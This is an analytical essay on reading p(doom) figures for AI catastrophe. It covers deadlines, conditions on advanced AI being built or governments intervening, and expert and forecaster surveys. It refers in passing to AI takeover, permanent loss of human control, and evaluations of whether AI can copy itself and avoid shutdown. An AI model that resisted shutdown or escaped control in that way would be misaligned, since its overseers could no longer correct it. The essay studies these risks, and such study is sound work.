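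The second reading puts the danger in the years just after AGI. Someone who gave the median answer to both questions might think that all of the danger falls within ten years of AGI and is the same whenever AGI arrives. She gives AGI a 50% chance of arriving by 2033, in which case the dangerous period ends by 2043. So at least half of her 25%, or 12.5 points, must fall before 2043. Under a constant hazard, only a little over 6 points would fall by then, and nearly two thirds of the 25 would come after 2050.

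The answers don't settle which reading is right, because the organizers asked about only one date. People who expected AGI sooner tended to give a higher risk, but the correlation was weak (−0.25). The comments support both readings. One respondent thought that competition would lead companies and countries to build superintelligence, and couldn't see how people would keep control of it, which fits a danger that begins when AGI arrives. Another thought complete extinction fairly hard to bring about and expected most of the risk to come from later effects of new technology, such as nuclear war after civilization collapses, a danger that could last for decades.

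### What happens to a disagreement over a thousand years

Another project asked about more than one period. In April and May 2023, the Forecasting Research Institute brought together the 22 people whose views on existential catastrophe appear in the previous section. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, is the institute's full report on the project, released in March 2024. The 11 "concerned" participants were all domain experts, referred by staff at Open Philanthropy, which funded the project, and by others in the effective altruism community. The 11 skeptics were nine superforecasters and two domain experts. Over eight weeks, the participants read, argued and looked for questions whose answers would change each other's minds. The median skeptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the median concerned participant spent 31.

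The central disagreement, about the probability of existential catastrophe by 2100, changed little during the study. The concerned group's median fell from 25% to 20%, and the skeptics' hardly moved from 0.10%. The best question found that could be checked by 2030 was whether evaluators would conclude that AI systems can copy themselves, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. For the pair of participants the researchers treated as typical, learning the answer would narrow a gap of 22.7 percentage points by only about 1.2 points on average.

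One participant suggested an extra survey about the longer term, which covered six bad outcomes. Three were routes to extinction: people using AI to cause it, AI causing it on purpose, and AI causing it by accident. The fourth was a fall in the human population to less than half its 2023 level. The last two were a drop in human well-being to below 4 out of 10, either because people misused AI or because AI did the damage without anyone directing it to. Well-being meant how people in the median country rate their own lives (in 2020–2022 this was Bolivia, at about 5.7).

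The table gives each group's median probability that at least one of the six outcomes happens in each period. The "per decade" columns convert these medians to a risk per decade, treating each group's medians as one person's forecast. For example, the skeptics gave a 12% chance that one of the outcomes happens between 2100 and 2200, and a 92.4% chance that none happens before 2100. If none has happened by 2100, the risk over the next century is therefore 13%, or about 1.4% per decade.

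| Period | Concerned | Per decade | Skeptics | Per decade |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before 2100 | 35% | 5.4% | 7.6% | 1.0% |
| 2100 to 2200 | 3% | 0.5% | 12% | 1.4% |
| 2200 to 3023 | 1% | 0.02% | 20% | 0.3% |
| None of the six by 3023 | 60% | | 70% | |

A constant hazard is a decent approximation of the skeptics' forecasts for nearly two centuries. It fits the concerned group's forecasts badly, because their risk per decade falls by a factor of more than ten after 2100 and by another factor of more than twenty after 2200. If their rate before 2100 had continued for the whole thousand years, they would have given at least one of the bad outcomes a 99.6% chance, but they gave 40%. Presumably they think humanity will be past the main danger if it reaches 2100 safely.

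The gap between the groups is much smaller over a thousand years, at 40% against 30%. The outcome was also broader, so how much of the narrowing comes from the longer horizon depends on how the gap is measured. As a ratio, most of the narrowing came from broadening the outcome. The concerned group's median was more than 160 times the skeptics' for existential catastrophe by 2100, but less than five times (35% against 7.6%) for the six outcomes by the same date. The longer horizon then reduced the ratio to about 1.3. In percentage points, broadening the outcome widened the gap from about 20 to about 27, and the longer horizon narrowed it to 10.

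The two groups were also worried about different outcomes. The skeptics' separate answers for the six outcomes by 2100 add up to about 7.6%, and the three routes to extinction account for less than 0.1 percentage points of that. Nearly all the rest is mass death that leaves survivors, or widespread misery. For the concerned group, extinction makes up about two thirds of the corresponding total. 80,000 Hours' *Why experts and forecasters disagree about AI risk* (2024) rightly concludes that even some skeptics see a real chance of a catastrophe in the next 1,000 years, but "catastrophe" there covers futures that many people wouldn't call doom. Nobody asked either group about extinction alone over the thousand years, so it isn't known how far their figures for that would converge.

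There are other reasons not to make too much of the 40% and 30%. Medians from separate questions don't have to sum to 100%, and the skeptics' four medians in the table sum to nearly 110%. Adding their medians for the three periods gives a total risk of about 40%, the same as the concerned group's, instead of 30%. Still, most of the concerned group were more pessimistic than the typical skeptic, since the skeptics' median 70% chance of avoiding all six outcomes was above the concerned group's 75th percentile. Each group had only 11 people, chosen because they disagreed strongly, so one or two different recruits could have moved the medians. Many participants also said they weren't claiming to predict the distant future with confidence.

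The longer horizon helps explain the disagreement about this century. Both groups thought it very likely that by 2100 AI would outperform people in more than 95% of economically relevant domains (88% for the concerned group, 90% for the skeptics). They differed on how long it would then take for AI to replace humans as the main force deciding what happens in the world. The concerned group's median year was 2045 and the skeptics' was 2450, although three of the 11 skeptics answered "never". Skeptics expected that some important tasks would remain that only people could do, and that AI would be slow to gain physical abilities. One said his view of the risk would be "substantially different" for the 22nd, 23rd or 24th century. For a skeptic like him, a low figure for 2100 largely reflects how slowly he expects these changes to happen, and doesn't mean he thinks AI is safe.

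### When does the clock start?

Some p(doom) figures have a fixed deadline, such as 2100, while others cover a period that starts when the forecast is made, such as "within the next decade." Still others count from the arrival of advanced AI, like Paul Christiano's 20% chance that most humans die within ten years of it. If such AI arrives in 2030, his ten years end in 2040, and if it arrives in 2070, they end in 2080. Converting his 20% into a probability for 2050 or any other calendar year therefore requires a forecast of when the AI will arrive.

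Suppose two people both think there is a 20% chance of extinction in the ten years after advanced AI arrives, and no chance before or after that. One is sure the AI will arrive in 2030 and the other is sure it will arrive in 2060. If asked for the probability of extinction by 2050, the first will say 20% and the second will say 0%, even though they agree about how dangerous the technology is.

A rolling period can also make a person seem to change their mind when they haven't. Suppose someone is sure that advanced AI will arrive in 2040, and today sees a 2% chance of extinction in each of the ten years after that and none in any other year. Her figure for "the next ten years" is 0% in 2026, 8% in 2034 and 20% in 2040, while her figure for extinction by 2100 is 20% in all three years. With a fixed date, a person's figure can fall although their view stays the same. For someone who believes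 the risk is a constant 10% per decade, the risk by 2100 is 54% in 2026 and 41% in 2050, because fewer decades are left.

A deadline counted from the arrival of advanced AI also depends on what counts as advanced AI. The summit's definition of AGI included physical work, and several respondents said this pushed their dates back. One thought their dates would be one to three years earlier if the definition covered only jobs done on a computer. If AI that can do all computer work is already dangerous, some of the danger comes before AGI as the summit defined it, and a figure for "ten years after AGI" would leave that danger out.

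The end of the period can also be unclear, because a catastrophe takes time. Buck Shlegeris and Ryan Greenblatt work at Redwood Research, a group that studies how to keep control of AI systems. In a discussion of the summit survey, Shlegeris put the chance of an AI takeover in the next ten years at about 35%. He mostly agreed with Greenblatt's estimate that extinction is about 25% likely after a takeover, which gives a combined chance of roughly 9%. But Greenblatt's 25% covers the 300 years after the takeover. He expected most of the deaths within a few years, but said full extinction could take considerably longer. The chance that such a takeover kills everyone within the ten years must therefore be lower than 9%. So although Shlegeris's 35% is much higher than Hubinger's "more than 10%", Hubinger's figure may well be the higher one for human extinction by 2036.

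Researchers can avoid some of this problem by stating which part of the event has to happen before the deadline. In the adversarial collaboration, a collapse counted if it began before 2100 and went on to last a million years. A question that includes permanent loss of control also largely avoids the problem, since a takeover in 2035 counts in 2035 no matter when the last person dies.

In a poll published no later than November 2026, the Swedish newspaper *Svenska Dagbladet* asked 50 researchers and experts about the risk that advanced AI would cause human extinction, or a comparable permanent and severe loss of human control over the future, before 2050. This definition, reproduced in Omni's news summary *Forskare är splittrade kring risken för möjlig AI-katastrof*, has both a fixed date and a broad outcome. Three mathematics professors at Chalmers University of Technology in Gothenburg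 gave the most pessimistic answers, putting the risk at 60–80%. Others thought the risk was low and the evidence for an AI catastrophe very weak, and a third group said that too little is known to make an estimate.

The newspaper asked about an outcome similar to the one in the summit survey, but with a deadline 50 years earlier. The summit's median of 25% by 2100 corresponds to only about 9% by 2050 if the risk is the same every year, or almost 25% if nearly all of it comes before 2050. The professors' estimates are far above both figures, so the deadline can't explain that gap. The deadline matters more for low answers, because a researcher who expected humans to lose control of AI around 2070 would have given the newspaper a low figure, and so would one who expected them never to lose it.

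## Does the number assume that advanced AI is built, or that nobody intervenes?

Someone who thinks superhuman AI would almost certainly end in disaster may still give a low figure for 2050, because they doubt anyone can build it by then or because they expect governments to intervene first.

### The chance that someone builds it

Let A stand for "someone builds advanced AI by the date in question". If the catastrophe D can't happen without A, then

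**P(D) = P(A) × P(D | A).**

Suppose A means that advanced AI is built and D means that AI causes a catastrophe. If only advanced AI could cause the catastrophe, P(D and A) equals P(D), so the definition of conditional probability gives P(D) = P(A) × P(D | A). Someone who also fears weaker AI, for example because it could help terrorists design a virus, has to add P(not A) × P(D | not A).

Two people can reach the same p(doom) from opposite beliefs. Suppose David thinks advanced AI has a 2% chance of arriving by 2050 and, if it arrives, a 50% chance of killing everyone by then. Eva puts those chances at 50% and 2%. Both have a p(doom) of 1%. If a company convinced them tomorrow that it had built such an AI, David's figure would rise to 50% and Eva's to 2%.

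In *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?*, the mathematician Sergiu Klainerman (2026), who considers fears of human extinction "widely exaggerated", makes an argument that would support a low P(A). He points out that present systems get better at objectives that people set for them, such as predicting the next word. He doubts that this could produce new ways of thinking, because nobody can name the objective that would have led a machine to calculus or quantum mechanics. He therefore expects humans to keep making the major advances in AI for the foreseeable future. He says much less about P(D | A). He treats the possibility that a superintelligent system might escape control as a separate concern, which arises from the ambition to build one. He would rather companies built powerful tools.

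Klainerman's argument lowers P(A) only if a dangerous AI must be able to invent something like calculus. Bengio argues in *FAQ on Catastrophic AI Risks* that it doesn't have to. An AI that was better than people at some things could do enormous harm by manipulating or paying people to act for it. If Bengio is right, Klainerman could be correct about the limits of AI without having shown that catastrophe is unlikely.

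### Yoshua Bengio's 20%

Yoshua Bengio gave Australia's ABC News his p(doom) in July 2023, saying he had "got around, like, 20 percent probability that it turns out catastrophic". *AI Experts on Catastrophe Scenarios*, a page on the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, quotes the remark. ABC News reported two of the inputs to his estimate, a 50% chance that AI would reach human-level capabilities within a decade and a greater than 50% chance that AI or people would turn the technology against humanity at scale. Those inputs multiply to more than 25%, so something else must have brought the total down to 20%.

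The missing input may be the chance that humanity defends itself successfully, which is part of a formula in the FAQ. There, Bengio asks experts for four probabilities:

- *a*: within ten years, people will know how to build superhuman AI (AI that outperforms humans on a vast array of tasks) at a cost that a midsize company can afford.
- *b*: if so, someone will deliberately instruct such an AI to do something catastrophic.
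- *c*: if so, someone will instruct it in ways that make it autonomous and dangerously misaligned, for example by giving it a strong drive to preserve itself.
- *d*: if either of those things happens, existing defenses will still protect humanity.

He then combines them:

risk = *a* × [1 − (1 − *b*)(1 − *c*)] × (1 − *d*).

The square bracket is the chance that at least one of the two kinds of dangerous instruction occurs, treating them as independent. He invites readers to supply the values and doesn't give his own. If *a* and the bracket are both 50% and existing defenses have a 20% chance of working, the total is 20%. If the bracket is 80%, defenses would need a 50% chance of working to keep the total at 20%.

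Whatever his other inputs were, dividing 20% by 50% gives 40%, the risk he implied if human-level AI arrives within the decade, assuming catastrophe requires such AI. His total was only 20% because he saw a 50% chance that human-level AI would not arrive in that time. Over a longer period, the total would be higher. In the FAQ, he was 95% confident that superhuman intelligence was 5 to 20 years away. If he thought arrival before 5 years was as unlikely as arrival after 20, he gave it a 97.5% chance of arriving within 20 years, and at the same 40% risk his total would be 39%. It might be somewhat lower, since he also thinks society has a better chance of adapting if AI improves slowly.

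All four statements in the FAQ assume "no structural and relevant regulatory change". The formula therefore gives the risk if governments do nothing new. If Bengio reached his 20% the same way, new laws could reduce the risk below 20%. He says that cutting access by a factor of 1,000 would reduce the overall probability by almost the same factor.

Suppose a million people can use such an AI, each is equally likely to start a catastrophe with it, and there is a 50% chance that at least one of them does. If only a thousand people could use it, the chance would be about 0.07%. A real restriction would probably reduce the risk by less, because it might not keep out the people most determined to misuse it.

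### Figures that begin with "if"

The title of Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, is a claim only about P(D | A), the probability of doom if advanced AI is built. "It" means superhuman AI. Suppose a reader gives the claim a 95% chance of being true and thinks there is a 20% chance that anyone builds such an AI by 2050. If the AI would kill everyone soon after it was built, that reader's p(doom) for 2050 is 19%.

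The online table that lists Paul Christiano at 50% lists Yudkowsky at more than 95%, with no condition attached. His overall figure may be that high if he thinks somebody will almost certainly build advanced AI. But he and Soares want governments to stop anyone from building it, and the title of their book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, doesn't indicate how likely they think governments are to do so.

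Holden Karnofsky, a former head of Open Philanthropy, appears in the same table at 10–90%, which makes him look almost completely undecided. The range comes from his August 2022 post about how people might align "transformative AI", meaning AI powerful enough to change the world as much as the industrial revolution did, if it arrived very soon. He assumed its arrival for the sake of argument and wrote that he didn't have much sympathy for anyone who put the odds of an AI takeover in that scenario below 10% or above 90%.

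Karnofsky was ruling out opinions he found unreasonable, so his own estimate could have been 15% or 85%. He was also not predicting that the scenario would happen. Someone who accepted his limits and saw a 30% chance of transformative AI arriving that soon would put the overall risk from it between 3% and 27%.

Geoffrey Irving, who has worked at OpenAI, Google DeepMind and the UK's AI Safety Institute, gave a figure of 50% in the autumn of 2026. According to a note in the online table, he meant the risk if someone creates artificial superintelligence. Klainerman cites an interview in which Irving put the risk of human extinction at about 50%, and notes that he didn't specify a time horizon. Both accounts could be accurate, since an estimate of the risk if superintelligence arrives doesn't require a date for its arrival. If the condition is left out, Irving sounds five times as worried as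 Evan Hubinger would be at 10% within the next decade. But if Irving thought superintelligence had a 20% chance of arriving in time to do its damage within that decade, his figure for the same period would also be 10%.

When Paul Christiano joined the board of OpenAI's nonprofit in September 2026, he attached two conditions to his warning about AI. El Balad's *إنذار من داخل OpenAI.. الذكاء الاصطناعي يهدد بانقراض البشر خلال 3 سنوات*, an Egyptian news report, translates his statement. If people build superintelligence without much more robust alignment, he wrote, he expects them to lose control of it permanently, and if that happens, most people may die. In the subheading above this passage, he warns of the death of most humans, with neither condition. Someone could sincerely make the same statement with an overall figure of 17.5%, based on a 50% chance that people build superintelligence that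 way, a 70% chance that they then lose control, and a 50% chance that most people die as a result.

P(D | A) is the more useful number for anyone deciding whether to build advanced AI, because building it makes A true. Suppose a person's p(doom) is only 10% because they see a 25% chance that anyone builds advanced AI. In 75 of the remaining 90 percentage points, nobody builds the AI and nobody gets its benefits, so the 10% chance of disaster comes with only a 15% chance of wonderful technology. If someone does build it, the chance of disaster is 40%.

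### What the speaker expects governments to do

Most forecasts about the future of AI also involve a guess about politics. Let I stand for a strong intervention, such as strict laws or an international pause. Then

**P(D) = P(I) × P(D | I) + P(not I) × P(D | not I).**

Suppose Nora thinks the risk is 40% with no government intervention and 10% with a strong one, and that the chance of a strong one is two in three. Her overall p(doom) is ⅔ × 10% + ⅓ × 40% = 20%. If she became convinced that governments would do nothing, her p(doom) would double to 40%, even though she had learned nothing new about AI.

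The two formulas can be combined, because an intervention can make it less likely that anyone builds advanced AI and can make the AI safer if someone does. Suppose Nora thinks there is an 80% chance that someone builds advanced AI if nobody intervenes, and a 50% chance despite a strong intervention. She can then answer at least six versions of the question.

| Nora's probability of doom | Calculation | Answer |
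|---|---|---|
| If nobody intervenes | 80% × 50% | 40% |
| If there is a strong intervention | 50% × 20% | 10% |
| Overall | ⅓ × 40% + ⅔ × 10% | 20% |
| If someone builds advanced AI | 20% ÷ 60% | 33% |
| If someone builds it and nobody intervenes | | 50% |
| If someone builds it despite a strong intervention | | 20% |

The 60% is her overall probability that someone builds advanced AI (⅓ × 80% + ⅔ × 50%). Her answers range from 10% to 50%, and 20% appears twice with different meanings.

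A low p(doom) can depend heavily on the expectation that people will intervene. In September 2026, 15, the pseudonymous founder of the website 15.ai, put the probability that AI makes humanity extinct by 2100 at less than 1%, reasoning that humanity would always find ways to intervene. Because that forecast assumes intervention, it should not be cited as a reason not to intervene. For example, someone who thinks the risk is 21% without regulation and 1% with it, and is 90% sure that regulation is coming, has a p(doom) of 3%. If lawmakers took the 3% to mean that the danger was small and voted down the regulation, the risk by that person's estimate would be 21%.

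Toby Ord's 2020 book *The Precipice* puts the risk from unaligned AI over the next hundred years at one in ten. Ord wrote that his estimates allow for humanity making serious efforts to reduce growing risks, and that they would have been substantially higher if he had assumed business as usual. He put all existential risks together at one in six, and compared humanity's course to Russian roulette with two bullets in the gun, one of which he expected it to remove in time. That suggests about one in three under business as usual. He didn't give a separate business-as-usual figure for AI, so doubling his one in ten would be a guess.

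Ord's one in ten also includes a forecast about technology. He told the 80,000 Hours podcast that it combined a roughly 50% chance that people would create something more intelligent than humanity this century with an 80% chance that humanity would survive the transition in charge of its future. Bengio, whose figure was 20%, also put the chance of advanced AI arriving at 50%, but he was looking ten years ahead and Ord a hundred. If Bengio used his published formula, only Ord was counting on governments to respond. The two figures therefore don't show that Bengio thought advanced AI was twice as dangerous as Ord did.

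Other speakers mention policy without making clear how their number accounts for it. In October 2026 Alex Turner, a former research scientist at Google DeepMind, told a summit in New Delhi that there was a one-in-three chance of AI killing humanity within ten years. EconoTimes' *Alex Turner Puts AI's 10-Year Risk of Killing Humanity* (2026) reports that he urged a slower pace for the largest training runs and added, "It depends on what we do next." One in three could be his average over everything people might do, or the risk if they carry on as they are. In the second case, if he thought there was an even chance of a slowdown that would cut the risk to 10%, his overall figure would be about 22%.

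### Marcus Williams's 70%

Marcus Williams, who works on safety oversight at OpenAI, wrote on X in September 2026 that human extinction within the next few years looked very likely unless AI was regulated or the labs coordinated a slowdown. When asked for a percentage, he answered 70% within three years if there is no regulation or slowdown, according to Aaj Tak's Hindi-language report *3 साल में खत्म हो सकती है इंसानी दुनिया?*. He added that regulation and a slowdown were both still quite possible. El Balad translates the original post and gives the same figure.

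Aaj Tak's article says that the 70% is Williams's own assessment and is conditional. Its headline omits the condition, reporting a 70% danger and asking whether the human world could end in three years. Klainerman took the figure from the website BeInCrypto and includes the condition in his note on it.

Williams clearly thinks that regulation or a slowdown would help, so his overall p(doom) must be lower than 70%. How much lower depends on how likely he thinks either is and how much risk he thinks would remain, and he hasn't given those numbers. If he sees a 50% chance of regulation or a slowdown and thinks either would reduce the risk to 10%, his overall figure is 40%. If he sees an 80% chance and thinks the risk would fall to 5%, it is 18%.

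He did not assume that superintelligence arrives. Unless he thinks weaker AI could kill everyone, he must therefore see at least a 70% chance that superintelligence will exist within three years if nobody slows the labs down. Someone who saw only a 10% chance of that could put the risk from superintelligence in that time no higher than 10%, even if they were certain it would kill everyone. Much of the disagreement between the two would be about the speed of AI progress.

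### The same experts under two assumptions

Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026), in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, asked the same group of people to make forecasts under two different policies. Their MIT study is the source of the 10% that NDTV set beside Geoffrey Hinton's. In late 2025, 272 experts took part in a three-round Delphi study, in which participants answer anonymously, read each other's reasons and can then revise their answers. The study covered 24 kinds of AI risk, and participants estimated the severity of those that matched their expertise.

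For each risk, the experts divided their probability among five levels of harm over the five years to late 2030. The top level, "catastrophic", covered the million deaths or $100 billion in losses that NDTV mentioned, as well as intangible harm on the scale of civilization, such as a global collapse of democracy. The experts did this for two scenarios. Under business as usual, organizations and governments continue their existing practices and add no further measures against AI risks. Under "pragmatic mitigations", they make practical, cost-effective efforts to reduce the risks.

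Under business as usual, the average probability of catastrophic harm was above 10% for 18 of the 24 risks. With pragmatic mitigations, it was at least 5% for all 24 but above 10% for only five: dangerous capabilities, weapons and cyberattacks, environmental harm, inequality and unemployment, and power centralization. The table shows some of the risks with the largest changes.

| Average probability of catastrophic harm by late 2030 | Business as usual | Pragmatic mitigations |
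|---|---|---|
| AI with dangerous capabilities | 21.5% | 12% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 21% | 12% |
| Power centralization | 18% | 11% |
| AI misalignment | about 17% | 9% |
| Competition between developers | 16.6% | 7% |

Policy makes a large difference to these answers. With mitigations, for instance, the estimated chance of a catastrophe from competition between developers falls by more than half. For dangerous capabilities, the average estimate is 21.5% without mitigations and 12% with them. An expert who agreed with both averages and saw an even chance of the mitigations would have an overall estimate of nearly 17%. A newspaper could truthfully report any of these three figures as that expert's estimate.

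The gap between the columns is only a rough measure of what policy can do. Saeri and colleagues deliberately kept the scenario descriptions short, and they acknowledge that the experts may have imagined quite different policies. One expert might have pictured better testing by companies, and another a treaty.

The count of 18 is even less reliable. Several of the averages must be close to 10%, which the researchers chose only as a reference level, and they warn that small changes to the definitions of harm could move individual risks across it. They also warn against concluding that at least one catastrophe is very likely. The risks overlap, and a single event, such as an attack with an AI-designed virus, could count under several of them. The probability of at least one catastrophe therefore can't be calculated as if the risks were independent, which would give 85% if each had a 10% chance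 (1 − 0.9^18). The researchers didn't ask the experts about the combined risk.

A million deaths is about one person in 8,000, so none of these probabilities is a p(doom) in the sense most people have in mind.

### "Unimpeded" at Harvard

*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) reports a survey of people who attended a talk Soares gave about his book at Harvard University on 11 March 2026. After the talk, he spoke with Greg Kestin, who teaches physics there, and took questions from the audience. Attendees answered the same survey before and after the event, and 89 of about 180 completed both.

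One survey adapted its main question from the AI Impacts question about extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment, and added this sentence: "Assume that companies developing AI technology proceed largely unimpeded by external intervention." Respondents' median answer before a talk was in the 40–60% range. AI researchers who answered the AI Impacts question in 2023, without the added sentence, gave a median of 5%.

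Kestin and Soares don't claim that the new wording accounts for the gap. They list it among several differences:

- People chose to attend an event with an alarming title.
- Members of a public audience differ from AI researchers.
- The audience picked one of seven ranges, while the researchers typed in a number.
- AI had advanced considerably in the more than two years between the surveys.

No one at Harvard answered the question without the added sentence, so the survey can't show how much that sentence mattered. But suppose an AI researcher who gave 5% overall agreed with the Harvard audience that the risk is 50% if companies go unimpeded. The researcher would have to be at least 90% sure that someone will seriously impede the companies, because even a 10% chance of unimpeded companies accounts for the full 5%. The researcher would also have to think that impeding them removes nearly all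 of the danger. Few people are likely to be so confident, so the other differences probably explain most of the gap.

After the event, the median answer rose by one range, to 60–80%, although the wording hadn't changed. Of the 35 people who changed their answer, 29 moved up and six moved down. The rise was largest among newcomers, and nine of the 15 people who had heard only a little about the topic gave a higher answer afterwards. None of the ten self-described experts moved up, and two moved down. People may also feel some pressure to agree with a speaker they have just heard, and Soares, who gave the talk, was one of the two researchers. So the sentence about external intervention isn't needed to explain why a Harvard audience would give higher answers than a survey of AI researchers.

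### How much intervention is "none"?

Speakers who say they are assuming no intervention still rule out different things. Christiano described a particularly extreme case in November 2026, at a series of AI safety talks named after Hinton. He said that if people tried to build AI as quickly as they could, in the easiest way, the chance of an AI takeover would be "something like a coin flip".

| Who | What the figure takes for granted | What could still happen |
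|---|---|---|
| Bengio | No structural and relevant regulatory change | Companies improve their own safety work |
| Williams | No regulation and no coordinated slowdown | One company slows down by itself |
| Saeri and colleagues | Organizations and governments add no AI-specific measures | Existing laws and safety practices continue |
| Kestin and Soares | Little external interference with AI companies | Companies agree among themselves to pause |
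| Christiano | The fastest and easiest route to advanced AI | Almost nothing that costs time or effort |

If the leading companies voluntarily agreed to pause for a year, neither Williams's condition nor Saeri and colleagues' assumption of business as usual would hold. The condition in the Harvard question arguably still would, because nobody outside the companies had interfered. Christiano's assumption is the strictest, since it rules out even precautions that the companies take today. Someone who expected companies to be quite careful on their own could consistently give 50% under Christiano's assumption and 15% under the Harvard one.

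At the same event, Christiano also gave an overall figure, a "maybe 20 percent" chance that within a year, problems with misaligned AI would prevent people from going about life normally, because they were dead or enslaved, or because of collateral damage. He said the risk would remain exceptionally high "even with realistic policy responses". *OpenAI Board Member Warns Public They Could Be “Dead or Enslaved” in One Year* (Wilkins, 2026), on the technology site Futurism, quotes both figures accurately but begins by saying that a coin toss may be the best odds of averting an AI takeover "over the next year or so". Christiano's coin flip was for the fastest route and had no date, and his one-year figure was 20%.

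Christiano's figures also don't imply a 40% chance (20% divided by 50%) that companies take the fastest route, because the 20% covers a single year and includes collateral damage and some risk on slower routes.

### Warnings that change the outcome

People who read a p(doom) can act on it, and their actions are part of what the forecaster was trying to predict. Jacob Coxon's resignation post had more than 170 million views within days, according to Klainerman. Afterwards, Anthropic's chief executive called for companies to slow the development of the most advanced models, and politicians began to talk about aggressive federal oversight. Axios reported that p(doom) had become a "gut-level question" for lawmakers, investors and millions of other people.

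Publishing a forecast can make it inaccurate. In a variation on Nora's example, the risk is still 40% without a strong intervention and 10% with one, but the chance of the intervention depends on the figure she publishes. If she publishes nothing, governments do nothing. For every 10 percentage points in her published figure, the chance of a strong intervention rises by 33⅓ percentage points.

| Published figure | Chance of a strong intervention | Actual risk |
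|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 40% |
| 10% | one in three | 30% |
| 20% | two in three | 20% |
| 30% | certain | 10% |

Suppose a forecaster is so influential that her published figure changes the risk. If she publishes 30%, governments take fright and act, and the risk falls to 10%. If she publishes 10%, they relax and the risk is 30%. In this example, only a figure of 20% is still correct after she publishes it. No real forecaster has this much influence, or knows how much they have, but hundreds of prominent people giving similar figures might affect policy noticeably.

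Suppose Nora says "40% if nobody intervenes", governments intervene, and no catastrophe follows. Her condition never came true, so the outcome doesn't show that she was wrong, as critics may claim, or that her warning saved anyone. Forecasters who care more about prevention than accuracy also have a reason to exaggerate, and listeners who suspect this may discount honest estimates.

Warnings can also increase the danger. Klainerman points out that the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic signed the 2023 statement that put the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war, and went on developing the technology at full speed. A government told that AI could soon be powerful enough to destroy humanity may decide it must get such AI before its rivals do. If warnings speed up the race, the danger could end up greater than the published figure.

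### Learning that a policy exists and choosing it

Conditional probabilities can mislead people about whether a policy works. P(D | I) is the probability that a person should assign to doom after *learning* that governments have intervened. A government considering an intervention needs to know the probability of doom if it *chose* to intervene, which the computer scientist Judea Pearl writes as P(D | do(I)). The two can differ a great deal because governments are more likely to intervene after something has gone badly wrong.

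Suppose advanced AI is equally likely to turn out hard or easy to control. If it is hard, frightening accidents will probably happen first, and these will push governments to act. A strong policy would halve the risk in either case.

| | AI is hard to control | AI is easy to control |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that governments adopt the policy | 80% | 10% |
| Risk of catastrophe without the policy | 60% | 4% |
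| Risk of catastrophe with the policy | 30% | 2% |

Someone who learns that governments have adopted the policy should raise their probability that AI is hard to control from 50% to 89% (40 ÷ 45), which puts the risk of catastrophe at about 27%. Someone who learns that governments have *not* adopted it can be fairly hopeful that AI is easy to control, and should put the risk at about 14%. Comparing these two figures makes the policy seem to roughly double the risk.

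Suppose a government chooses the policy before it knows whether AI is hard to control. The two cases are still equally likely, so the risk is 16% with the policy and 32% without it. The policy halves the overall risk because it halves the risk in each case. Anyone who subtracted the figures in the previous paragraph and advised against the policy would be confusing the policy's effect with the reason governments adopt it.

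Comparing forecasts for places with and without strict rules can also overstate the effect of the rules. This happens if only cautious, well-run countries adopt them and their companies would have been careful anyway.

The same problem affects assumptions about technology. If superintelligence arrives by 2029, progress will have been very fast and researchers will have had little time to make it safe. A person might therefore give a much higher P(D | A) for arrival by 2029 than for arrival by 2060. But a company that could build it in 2029 and is deciding whether to wait needs to know how much safer it would be to build the same system later, after more safety research.

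People can interpret an assumption in a question in different ways. Saeri and colleagues asked experts to assume that governments and organizations make pragmatic efforts to reduce AI risks. One expert might have imagined the world of late 2025 with those efforts added, while another might have considered what would have to go wrong before governments made them, and so given a higher risk. Williams's "if" is easier to interpret because he was urging governments and labs to act, so it must refer to the consequences of their choice.

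## Is the number a belief, a calculation or an echo?

Even when the outcome, date and assumptions are clear, a reader needs to know where the number came from. In 2023 an interviewer asked Victoria Krakovna, a research scientist at Google DeepMind, how likely she was to die from AI before 2100. She said about 20%, "off the top of my head", as quoted on the website of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Joseph Carlsmith arrived at 5% in a long report. Two economists have used other people's p(doom) figures as inputs to a model of economic growth, and a chatbot will produce a figure of its own in seconds.

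### Geoffrey Hinton's two figures

In June 2024 Hinton told METR, an organization that tests what AI models can do, that he put the existential threat from AI at more than 50%. He said he avoids giving that figure because other people think the threat is lower, and that a figure that "takes into account the opinions of everybody I know" would be 10–20%.

The first figure is an independent impression, what a person believes from their own reasoning before accounting for other people's opinions. The second is an all-things-considered view, what the person believes after weighing those opinions. Hinton can hold both without contradiction, but readers usually see only one. *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* gives the 50% on its website and leaves out the 10–20%, while most news reports give the 10–20% and leave out the 50%. Someone who saw the two figures in different places would probably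 think Hinton had changed his mind.

His independent impression was partly a statement of ignorance. At the same event he described himself as slightly depressive and said that "we haven't got a clue, so 50% is a good number". But this reasoning gives different answers depending on how one divides up the possibilities. With two outcomes, doom and no doom, each gets 50%. If there are three (AI kills everyone, AI takes control and lets people live, or people stay in charge), each gets a third, and existential catastrophe, which covers the first two, gets 67%.

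The move from 50% to 10–20% was a large one. A simple way to describe it is as a weighted average:

all-things-considered view = *w* × own impression + (1 − *w*) × average of other people's views,

where *w* is the weight a person gives to their own reasoning. If Hinton's impression was 50% and the people he knows averaged 5%, he would arrive at 15% by giving his own reasoning a weight of about 22%. If they averaged 10%, the weight would be 12.5%. He didn't describe any such calculation, and the 5% and 10% are invented. But unless his acquaintances are very optimistic, most of the 10–20% comes from them. People quote it because Hinton is a Nobel laureate who helped to invent the technology, and it is the figure in which his own judgment counts for less.

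An all-things-considered view can also inherit mistakes. According to a note on the same website, Hinton wrongly said earlier in the recording that Eliezer Yudkowsky was 99.999% sure of disaster, a level of confidence that would be "insane". The error probably made little difference to Hinton's range, since Yudkowsky's real figure is also very high, but anyone who later adjusted their own view in light of Hinton's would have absorbed a little of the error too.

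### Counting the same opinion twice

A person who has to decide what to do should normally act on their all-things-considered view, which takes other people's opinions into account, since others may have noticed something they missed. This deference becomes a problem when somebody else collects several such views and averages them.

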